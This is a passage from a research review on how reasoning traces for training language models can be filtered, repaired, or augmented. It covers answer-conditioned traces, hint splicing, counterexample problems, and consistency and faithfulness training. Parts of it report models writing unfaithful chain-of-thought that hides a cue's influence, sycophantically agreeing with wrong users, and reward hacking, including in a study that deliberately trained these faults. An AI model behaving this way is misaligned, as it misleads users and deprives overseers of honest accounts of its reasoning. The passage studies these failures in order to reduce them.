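The researchers collected 4,780 reasoning traces with correct answers from two large models and used Qwen3.5-27B as an editor that could delete text but not rewrite it. The editor looked for the point where the reasoning already supported the answer, then marked later sentences that could be deleted, leaving the final answer in place. The researchers also trained a much smaller model to predict where the editor would cut, training it on traces from one source and testing it on traces from the other. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics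 tests.

| Student and source of traces | Original traces | Cut by the editor | Cut by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen traces | 36.3% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek traces | 41.1% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen traces | 81.4% | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek traces | 81.3% | 83.3% | 82.6% |

The gains for the Llama student are large. The stronger Qwen student's gains come mostly from AMC23, where the editor's cuts helped it solve three more of the 40 problems with one set of traces and two more with the other.

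To see what the deleted text was doing, He and colleagues measured how predictable the answer was at each point in a trace. If P is the trace so far and the answer has tokens a₁ to a_L, their measure is

−(1/L) Σ log p(aᵢ | P, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

A lower value means the answer is easier for an evaluating model to predict. The value fell steadily through the part the editor kept and rose through the part it deleted. The deleted text was making a settled answer less certain, and a student that imitates it may learn to do the same. The Llama student trained on edited traces wrote responses that were roughly half as long or shorter.

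Length could still be part of the explanation. When He and colleagues cut a similar amount of text at random places, the Llama student scored only 29.0%, compared with 49.3% with the small model's cuts. But random cuts often remove steps that the solution needs, so the comparison shows that the place of the cut matters but does not isolate the effect of length. They acknowledge that doing so would take further experiments.

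This method doesn't look for invalid steps, so a flaw before the conclusion stays in the data. It could even create a flawed solution, because if a model guesses the right value and justifies it only in a later check, deleting the check removes the justification.

### Merging the steps that several solutions share

Another kind of repair compares several solutions to the same problem. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, assume that sound steps recur across solutions while mistakes vary. Their system, CRAFT, builds one solution from five:

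1. A model writes five solutions without seeing the answer.
2. The system removes steps whose vocabulary has unusually little in common with the rest.
3. The model turns each solution into a graph, with steps as points and logical dependencies as links, and the system merges the five graphs.
4. The system drops weakly supported links and puts the remaining steps in logical order.
5. The model writes a new solution one step at a time, following that order.

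The weight of a link e in the merged graph is

W(e) = (1/5) Σ wᵢ(e)

where wᵢ(e) is between 0 and 1 and depends mostly on the model's stated confidence in the link. It is 0 if solution i doesn't contain the link. The system keeps links with a weight of at least 0.3.

CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of eight comparisons. On the competition problems of Omni-MATH, GPT-5.4-nano got 33.7% right with ordinary reasoning, 48.8% by taking the most common answer from several attempts, and 55.5% with CRAFT. In a separate test, CRAFT scored 54.9% with five solutions and 48.8% with only one, when there were no others to compare it with. Most of the improvement over ordinary reasoning therefore seems to come from reorganising and rewriting a solution rather than from comparing several.

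The merged solutions also scored better on automatic measures of fluency, closeness to the problem and freedom from contradiction. These measures don't show that each step follows from earlier ones. The main experiments evaluate the merged solutions themselves, so they don't show whether a student would learn more from them.

Consensus works badly when most of the solutions make the same mistake. If a link has a weight of 0.8 in each solution that contains it, CRAFT keeps the link when it appears in at least two of the five solutions. A faulty inference that the model makes in 60% of its attempts therefore has a 91% chance of being kept, compared with 8% for a valid inference that appears in 10% of attempts.

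Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus can amplify shared errors and suggest that using more solutions would reduce the problem. More solutions would help filter out mistakes that appear in only a few of them, but not common mistakes. With 25 solutions, the common mistake in this example would survive 99% of the time, and the rare valid inference would almost never survive. This problem is most likely to occur on hard questions. Mang and colleagues found 32 problems on which every right answer from a small model rested on flawed reasoning, and merging such solutions would leave little valid reasoning to recover.

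Before building CRAFT, the team tried the simpler approach of giving the model the correct answer and asking it to explain. This did not consistently improve the quality of the reasoning across four models. On GSM8K, the explanations got slightly worse for all four.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

Giving the model the answer is nevertheless a common way to obtain solutions to problems it can't solve. STaR did this for failed problems and removed the supplied answer before training. Zelikman and colleagues called this step rationalisation, and added it because their training loop stopped improving the model once it had learned all it could from the problems it already solved.

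Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the model trained with rationalisation also trained for ten more rounds. Some of the reasoning was poor even when the answer was right. In a typical failure, the model asserted that the answer must have the property in the question, then that the chosen option had it, without explaining why.

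In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the harm this practice does to a modern reasoning model. Qwen3-8B wrote traces under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The team kept only traces with the right answer, on the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set with the same settings, leaving the answer out of the training prompts.

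The table shows averages over three training runs, with the losses calculated before rounding.

| Test | Traces written without the answer | Traces written with the answer | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

The model already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training, so it learned nothing new there from its own ordinary traces. Training on its answer-conditioned traces seriously hurt its performance, lowering its score by about 20 points on the two hardest levels but not at all on the easiest problems.

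The model trained on answer-conditioned traces did worse partly because it failed to finish some problems. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems within a generous limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the other version. Even on problems where both gave an answer, it scored 9.5 points lower. The answer-conditioned traces were usually shorter, but that wasn't the cause, since training on ordinary traces cut to the same length still gave 95.0% accuracy.

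### Why seeing the answer does harm

Lee and colleagues offer an explanation based on whether the model writing the solution has already seen the answer. A model that solves a problem x unaided draws its reasoning r from p(r | x), while one that has also seen the answer y draws from p(r | x, y) and can justify y without searching for it. Training on the second kind of reasoning teaches the student to write reasoning that depends on y, although the student will see only x. Zelikman and colleagues had described the same shift in 2022 but thought it might lead to better reasoning.

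One sign of this shift is that the answer appears early in the trace. When the prompt included the answer, 47.4% of traces contained it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% when the prompt left it out. The student learned this pattern and gave its answers earlier on new problems.

The team then split the answer-conditioned traces by whether they mentioned the answer early, and trained on each group separately. In one run, training on the early group gave 64.2% on MATH-500, and training on the other group gave 86.2%. Ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so differences between the problems don't explain the gap. Two more runs showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

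Deleting the line in each early trace that first stated the answer raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. That line was typically about 1.4% of the text. The increase is striking because the rest of each trace still came from a model that had access to the answer.

The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and state it only at the end, the student scored 90.7%. With two instructions that were more neutral, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. The bridging model also sees the answer but did no comparable damage, perhaps partly because it was asked to connect neighbouring steps rather than to argue towards a conclusion.

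### The comparison of eight models

The team repeated the experiment with seven other reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. In the table, "rise in early answers" is how much more often a model stated the answer early when it could see the answer. The last three columns give MATH-500 results after training.

| Model | Before training | Rise in early answers | Without the answer | With the answer | Loss in points |
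|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6% | +26.2 | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | +26.6 | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 95.4% | +17.9 | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | +20.8 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4% | +11.1 | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2% | +9.3 | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6% | +11.0 | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
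| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8% | −0.2 | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The correlation between the rise and the loss is 0.96. The rise is a useful warning sign because a developer can measure it on a small sample of traces before training. For four of the models, the team predicted the loss before evaluating the trained versions. They predicted 17.4 points for Nemotron-8B, which lost 17.6, and 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8.

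Eight models are a small sample, and six of them had only one training run. The team also excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise, because both trained versions broke down and rarely gave an answer. For the model in the last row of the table, seeing the answer did little harm, but training on either set of its own traces lowered its accuracy by at least 12 points.

The two DeepSeek-Qwen models with smaller gains both scored lower after training on answer-conditioned traces than after training on ordinary ones, but the 7B model still improved on its original score. A developer who compared only its scores before and after training would conclude that the answer-conditioned data had helped.

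Lee and colleagues also imitated STaR more closely by showing the model the answer only for problems it had failed. Adding the resulting solutions to the ordinary ones lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%. This differs from STaR's original result, but STaR used an older, weaker model that had little skill to lose. STaR's clearest gain was also on a multiple-choice test. The 2026 study found no clear loss on multiple-choice tests, but the models it ran on those tests had all been trained on mathematics.

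The harm also appeared in programming, where showing the model a reference solution lowered the student's score by 9.5 points on one test and 9.2 on another, even though all the training programs had passed their own tests. A trace can therefore be bad training material because of how it was produced. The researchers did not judge whether individual steps were valid in either subject, so the results don't show that answer-conditioned traces contain more invalid steps.

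### Hints at the point of failure

The simplest remedy is to let the model work without the answer, but this leaves nothing to train on when every attempt fails. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SPLICE that gives the model help only where it gets stuck.

It uses three models. The demonstrator, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, writes the trace without access to a reference solution. The tutor, Google's Gemini 2.5, has a human-written reference solution and supplies the hints. The student, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learns from the finished traces.

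When the demonstrator finishes a solution, the tutor compares it with the reference five times and accepts it only if all five verdicts agree. Otherwise, the tutor identifies which parts of the argument are correct, cuts the trace after the last paragraph that made progress, and adds a hint. The demonstrator continues from there, for up to 15 rounds.

Hints come in five strengths. The weakest names the next goal. The next three add, in turn, the claim to establish, a method, and an outline of the argument. The strongest carries out the one step where the demonstrator is stuck. Hint strength goes up one level after a round without progress and down one level after a round with progress.

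Early on, the demonstrator often ignored hints or stopped reasoning when it reached one, so the team had the tutor rewrite each hint in the demonstrator's own style. For 200 tokens after each hint, they also blocked the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using words such as "wait" and "but" to change direction.

They ran SPLICE on 2,500 AIME and olympiad problems. The demonstrator solved 768 without help and 1,362 with hints, and failed on the remaining 370. The team then applied two filters:

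- One removed 121 traces with faults in the text, such as damage from automatic shortening, reasoning that had leaked into the final solution, or a solution to a different problem.
- The other removed a further 219 in which the tutor had given its strongest hints without any progress.

The student's AIME score covers 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. For proofs, the student made 32 attempts at each of 45 olympiad problems, and judge models marked each final write-up from 0 to 7. The judges' combined marks correlated at 0.80 with human marks on a sample of 90 proofs.

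| Training traces | Number | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts without hints | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 of 1,440 |
| Problems solved without hints | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, unfiltered | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, faulty text removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, both filters | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

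The proof scores are valuable because they measure the quality of the argument itself, which most studies of augmentation do not. They rose, but the mean is still very low, at 1.15 out of 7. SPLICE with faulty text removed outperformed training on all attempts without hints by more than chance would readily explain. On AIME, it also clearly outperformed training on the 768 problems solved without hints, but the 0.11 difference in mean proof score could be due to chance.

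Filtering out faulty text raised the number of very good proofs from 25 to 41, although the mean fell slightly. Filtering out the traces with fruitless hints barely changed the scores, but the student finished its reasoning unprompted in 927 of 1,440 proof attempts, up from 820. Lee and colleagues also saw students fail to finish after training on answer-conditioned traces. In both cases, the student learned from a writer that received a lot of help, so the student may not have learned how to reach a conclusion alone.

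### The difference between a hint and an answer

A weak hint reveals less than an answer does, and SPLICE also keeps the hint in the trace. In rationalisation, the developer deletes the answer from the prompt, so every later step may depend on information the student isn't given. In SPLICE, if h is the hint and c the reasoning before it, the demonstrator writes the rest from p(r | x, c, h), and the student is also given x, c and h when it learns those steps. Only the hint depends on hidden knowledge, and hints make up 3.5% to 4.6% of the training tokens.

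The student also has to learn to write the hints. After training on SPLICE traces with faulty text removed, it produced hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, usually on problems near the limit of its ability. Mahdavi and colleagues can't say whether writing these passages caused the higher scores. They suggest testing this by excluding the hint tokens from the training loss, but have not done so.

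The distinction is less clear at the strongest level. If the demonstrator is stuck on the last step of an AIME problem, carrying out that step can reveal the answer.

The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared two ways of writing traces for problems the model could already solve and found that ordinary traces were better. Mahdavi and colleagues added problems the demonstrator had failed, for which no successful ordinary trace was available. The harm Lee and colleagues found also came mainly from asking the model to argue towards a known answer, which the demonstrator in SPLICE never had to do.

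The kind of student may also matter. Qwen3-8B is a thinking model, trained to reason at length before answering, while the SPLICE student is an instruction-tuned model without that training. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that hidden knowledge in the teacher affects the two kinds of model differently.

In their experiments, the student writes its own attempt and a copy of the same model, with a reference solution in its prompt, acts as teacher. The teacher writes nothing. For each token yₜ in the attempt, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

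Σ D(p_teacher(· | x, s, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), p_student(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where s is the reference solution and D measures the difference between two distributions. This lowered the average competition scores of all five thinking models in the main test, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. In a separate test with a larger teacher, a small thinking model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% if the teacher had no solution and fell to 35.0% if it had one. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

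Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to points where the reasoning could go several ways. A teacher that knows the solution is rarely unsure, so it discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to reconsider less. SPLICE seems to have the opposite effect. Its hinted traces contained about ten times as many points of high uncertainty as the demonstrator's ordinary traces, and its student explored more after writing its own hint.

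The evidence that instruction-tuned models are safer is weak. Two of them improved by 0.6 points each after training on arithmetic puzzles, while one of the two matching thinking models improved by 1.6 and the other fell by 1.1. Mahdavi and colleagues accept that their success may depend on the kind of student, on the demonstrator writing its own reasoning, or on both. Training a thinking model on spliced and answer-conditioned traces for the same failed problems would help separate these explanations.

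## Adding altered problems that a flawed method gets wrong

Filtering and repair both work on the solutions, but a developer can also change the problems. If a flawed method and a valid one give the same answer to every training problem, the developer can't tell them apart by checking answers. If the developer adds problems on which the two methods give different answers, an ordinary answer check can reject the flawed one.

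In the averages example, the correct average of a and b is their arithmetic mean, (a + b)/2. The model that multiplied the numbers and took the square root had calculated the geometric mean, √(ab). For positive numbers, the gap between the two is

(a + b)/2 − √(ab) = (√a − √b)²/2

which is zero only when a = b. The flawed method therefore gets 4 and 4 right but 2 and 8 wrong. The new numbers need some care. For 9 and 10, the means are 9.5 and about 9.49, and a check that rounds to one decimal place would pass both.

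Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, four with the valid method and four with the flawed one. On 4 and 4, every attempt gets the right answer, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. On 2 and 8, the valid attempts get +1 and the flawed ones get −1, so training discourages the flawed method. Outcome filtering benefits less because it still keeps the four flawed solutions to the first problem. Adding four valid solutions to the second only reduces the flawed share of the kept solutions from a half to a third. Removing the rest would require dropping the original problem or checking its solutions some other way.

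Several of the flaws that Mang and colleagues catalogued have similar counterexamples.

| Flawed method | Problem it gets right | Problem it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a digit shared by top and bottom | 16/64 = 1/4 | 12/24, where it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2 |
| Test n = 1, 2 and 3, then generalise | Is n² + n always even? | Is n² + n + 41 always prime? (It is 41² for n = 40.) |
| Divide by x without considering x = 0 | Solve x² = 2x for positive x | Solve x² = 2x for any x, where it misses 0 |

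Altered problems also make the flaw easier for a judge model to catch, since the judges in Sun and colleagues' study rarely missed a flaw when the answer was wrong too. However, this approach works only if the flawed method gives wrong answers to some problems. A solution that skips a step of a sound method will get the altered problems right too.

### Word-overlap shortcuts in language inference

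This idea is older than today's reasoning models. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right just by noticing that the first sentence contains every word of the second, but that shortcut fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

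McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that MNLI, a standard training set, did little to discourage the shortcut, with 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence had a negation that the second lacked, so a model could get those right by learning a separate rule about negation.

McCoy and colleagues wrote a test with 30 sentence patterns. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the rest. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test but averaged only 12% on the patterns where the shortcut fails. The team then added 30,000 new examples of these patterns to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. After training on the expanded data, BERT scored 100% on both halves of the test and did no worse on MNLI. A simpler model that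 ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI, probably because it couldn't represent the distinction the new examples were meant to teach.

BERT could have memorised the patterns, so the team repeated the training with six patterns withheld at a time and tested it on those.

| Withheld pattern | Correct verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not implied | 0% | 100% |
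| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Not implied | 8% | 84% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Not implied | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Implied | 100% | 0% |

BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 withheld patterns that defeat the shortcut, but fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 where the shortcut works. The training carried over to new patterns, but it also made BERT reject implications it had previously recognised.

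The last row shows how this can happen. With that pattern withheld, the only passive sentences added were ones where the correct verdict was "not implied", and BERT seems to have learned to give that verdict for every passive sentence. A developer who adds problems that a shortcut gets wrong should therefore also add similar-looking problems that the shortcut gets right, or the model may learn a new shortcut.

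McCoy and colleagues also tried a different test made up of comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another. On cases where the shortcut fails, the added sentences raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suspect the gain was smaller for long sentences because most of the added sentences were short.

### Edited examples and the features they miss

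McCoy and colleagues had to identify the shortcut before they could write examples against it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to avoid that step in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, without making unnecessary changes. Simple models trained on ordinary reviews had learned that "romantic" predicts a positive review and "horror" a negative one. The workers left such words alone, so when the original and edited reviews were combined, each word appeared about equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either.

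The team compared two training sets of 3,400 reviews, one with only ordinary reviews and one in which half were edited versions of the other half.

| BERT's accuracy on | Ordinary reviews only | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

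The last three rows are the best evidence that the edits helped. The gain on edited film reviews may come partly from learning the workers' editing style, since a version of BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

The method did less well on language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman compared edited examples with a similar amount of ordinary new data. The edited examples gave no advantage on tests from other datasets, and could make a model less robust on examples designed to be difficult. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence. If writing a new example takes about as long, editing has no obvious benefit.

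Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and the statement to check is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the model learns to look only at verbs and may miss a wrong number.

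They make the same point with a simple linear model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose two valid features of the text have average values yμ₁ and yμ₂. An editor flips the label by changing only the first feature. The second keeps its value, so it now appears once with label y and once with label −y. Its covariance with the label over the combined data is

½μ₂ − ½μ₂ = 0

and the model learns to ignore it, just as it ignores "horror" in a film review. Joshi and He prove that this can leave the model worse off than having no edited examples, if the edited feature carries too little of the useful information.

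Their experiments support this. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sets of 1,400 inference examples. Half of each set were originals, and the other half were edits of a single kind.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Edits that insert words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Edits that replace words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

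Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on tests of that kind but lowered it on tests of other kinds. Mixing more kinds of edit improved accuracy on an outside test, even though the total number of examples stayed the same. Collecting more edits helped less and less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data worked better. The edits also strengthened an old shortcut, treating negation as a sign of contradiction. Workers often used "not" to create a contradiction, and the resulting models did worse on sentences that contain a negation but contradict nothing.

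One remedy is to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, rather than changing as few words as possible. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification, in some settings more than training on human edits did.

The editors in Kaushik and colleagues' method therefore have to know and vary, between them, everything that legitimately affects the answer, but they don't have to know which shortcuts a model uses.

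### Training a model to ignore a misleading cue

Models that reason in writing can also rely on shortcuts in the prompt. If a user suggests an answer, the model may write an argument for it without mentioning the suggestion. When the suggestion is right, the response passes a check of its final answer even if the argument has little to do with the problem. A developer can expose the shortcut by changing the suggestion and keeping the problem the same.

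Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with written reasoning and no misleading cue in the prompt.
2. The researchers add a cue to the prompt, in which the user suggests an answer chosen at random.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning in response to the altered prompt.

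Because the suggestion is random, it is sometimes right, so the model learns to ignore it rather than oppose it. The method doesn't need correct answers or checked steps.

The team measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. They trained the model only on the suggested-answer cue and tested it on new question sets with that cue and eight others. As a control, they trained another version on the model's own reasoning with no cues added. The table gives the increase in percentage points, except in the "Are you sure?" and option-order rows, which show how often the model changed its answer.

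| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square that marked right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer placed in the model's own reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
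| Earlier examples in which good bets always won | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The training reduced the effect of the suggested-answer cue by 86% and the effect of the other eight cues by 37% on average. The control reduced the effect of those eight by 12%, so the altered prompts account for only part of the 37%. Variety mattered here too, since the average reduction on the other cues was only 20% when the team used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases.

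The method barely helped when the prompt contained a full argument for a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from such an argument, whereas the other cues bias it towards a particular option. The training also didn't make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases of the same question. The method can't correct for the effect of option order, because every multiple-choice prompt puts its options in some order, so no prompt is free of this cue.

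The researchers also read 971 reasoning traces on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Before training, 27.2% of the model's traces argued coherently for the wrong answer that the cue suggested, compared with 15.1% afterwards. This reduction is useful because a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion is hard to catch by checking steps, especially when the reader doesn't know the answer. It shows that the cue sways the model less, but not that each step is valid, and if the model's original reasoning is flawed, fine-tuning teaches it to repeat the flaw.

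### When consistency strengthens the fault

Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger directly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to have a particular fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. The table shows their results for Chua and colleagues' method, with 20 runs per fault on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

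| Fault | Average change in points | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting weaknesses in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | 19 |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.5 | 19 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | 14 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | +10.0 | 7 |

The sycophancy experiment resembles the averages problem. Africa and Mani trained the models on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right, so a model could reach the correct verdict either by checking the answer or by simply agreeing. In the test, the user could be wrong, for example by proposing 8 for 48 and 18 when the answer is 6. Consistency training made the models agree with such mistakes more often on average, though this could be due to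 chance. The evidence was stronger for a related method that makes a model's internal activations consistent instead of its text, which raised sycophancy by 18.8 points and improved only 2 of 20 runs.

Africa and Mani say their result differs from earlier ones because their models were already sycophantic, so the reasoning those models wrote for the clean prompts often contained the same fault. This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit their own example very well, because the clean prompt there asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no user opinion for the model to agree with.

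They also propose that consistency training removes faults that vary between responses and strengthens those that take the same form every time. The models' sycophantic replies followed a fixed template, while their reward hacking took many forms. If this is right, the method is risky when a model uses a shortcut habitually. For the divisor problems, a more direct remedy would be to add conversations in which the user is wrong and train the model on the correct answer.

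### Counterfactual Simulation Training

A developer could also aim to make the model's reliance on a shortcut visible. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a reasoning trace if a reader can use it to predict how the model would answer a changed question. The method has five steps, and each round of training repeats the last four:

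1. The researchers take a two-option question and add a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The changed question is the same one without the cue.
2. The model answers both versions.
3. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's trace and its answer. It then predicts the model's answer without the cue. A correct prediction counts as evidence that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually influenced the answer.
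4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the trace to state how the cue affected the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. Fine-tuning makes faithful traces more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

For a question with a faithful trace r⁺ and answer y⁺, and an unfaithful trace r⁻ and answer y⁻, the training loss is roughly

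−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The weight R is larger if the trace changes the prediction the simulator would make from the answer alone. This puts more emphasis on traces that inform or mislead the reader.

One physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. A hidden comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b simply called that answer correct. After training, it worked out that the force would double, wrote that the comment seemed wrong, and gave the comment's answer anyway. The final answer is still wrong, but a reader can now see why the model gave it.

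This is the intended result, since the method isn't designed to stop a model from using cues. When a cue points to the right answer, the trained model's output should mention that the model relied on it, which would make the solution easier for a filter to find. Hase and Potts did not test such a filter.

### What improved and what did not

To score the traces, Hase and Potts combined the simulator's recall (the share of cue-influenced answers it detected) with its false-alarm rate:

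G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Attributing every answer to the cue would score zero because of the false alarms. On four datasets, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, a language-inference dataset, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The simulator did no better when given only the answers, so the improvement came from the traces.

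Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt worked much less well than training. With the best such prompt, which described the test to the model, the score was 25 points below that of the trained Qwen3-235B. Rewriting was also more efficient than plain reinforcement learning, which samples several traces and rewards the faithful ones. Training reached a score of 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten hours without it. On cues absent from training, the score was 81% with rewriting and about 67% with plain reinforcement learning.

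The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU questions, also improved on other datasets. Its score rose from 54.7% to 89.8% on school science questions and from 24.7% to 71.8% on medical exam questions. Answer accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points in these experiments.

The method failed on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. After training on these cues, Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. The model fitted the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Hase and Potts note that language models have long had trouble with negation, which may partly explain this.

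Gains were also small when a language model wrote more varied changes to the questions. In one SNLI example, a man with a backpack looks at objects on the ground, and the model must decide whether this implies he is hiking. It answers no, and its trace suggests that he might be on a street. The changed question puts him on a mountain trail, and the model still answers no, so the street was not the deciding factor. After training, the trace instead suggests that he might just be standing, and the simulator uses it to correctly predict the model's answer to the changed question. But across such questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better traces, and on MMLU there was no gain.

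Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and these broader changes. This matters for mathematics, where an altered problem usually has different numbers or conditions rather than an added opinion. The test measures whether a trace predicts behaviour. Changing a written step to see whether the answer changes is a different test, and neither establishes that the steps are valid.

### Guessing the shortcut first

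Most of these methods require someone to know or guess what the model is relying on. McCoy and colleagues started from a known shortcut, and Chua and colleagues needed a version of the prompt without the cue. Hase and Potts tested this dependence by adding the cue only to the changed question, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect its answer. It had to guess which of several cues to discuss, and often guessed wrong.

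Even the averages problem has this difficulty. Adding thousands of pairs like 2 and 8 will expose a model that uses the geometric mean, but not one that always averages the smallest and largest numbers, because that rule is right for every pair. For 2, 3 and 10, it gives 6 instead of 5. The developer would have to think of using more than two numbers to find this flaw, since randomly changing the values in each pair would never reveal it.

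Transfer to new shortcuts reduces the problem, but it is hard to predict. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in how well their training transferred to different cues. The training worked well against an incorrect example solution but poorly against a wrong answer in the model's own reply, even though both cues present a wrong answer as correct.

Developers can get some of the missing information from the model's own solutions. If a reader or a judge model finds an invalid step, developers can often use it to find a problem on which the same step gives a wrong answer. For example, if a model cancels the 6s in 16/64 and correctly gets 1/4, they could try 12/24, where cancelling the 2s gives the wrong answer. A program could also vary the number of quantities, their signs and the conditions of a problem, compute the correct answers, and look for variations on which the model suddenly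 fails. Neither method is sure to find every shortcut, and both are hardest to apply when there is no simple way to compute the new answer.

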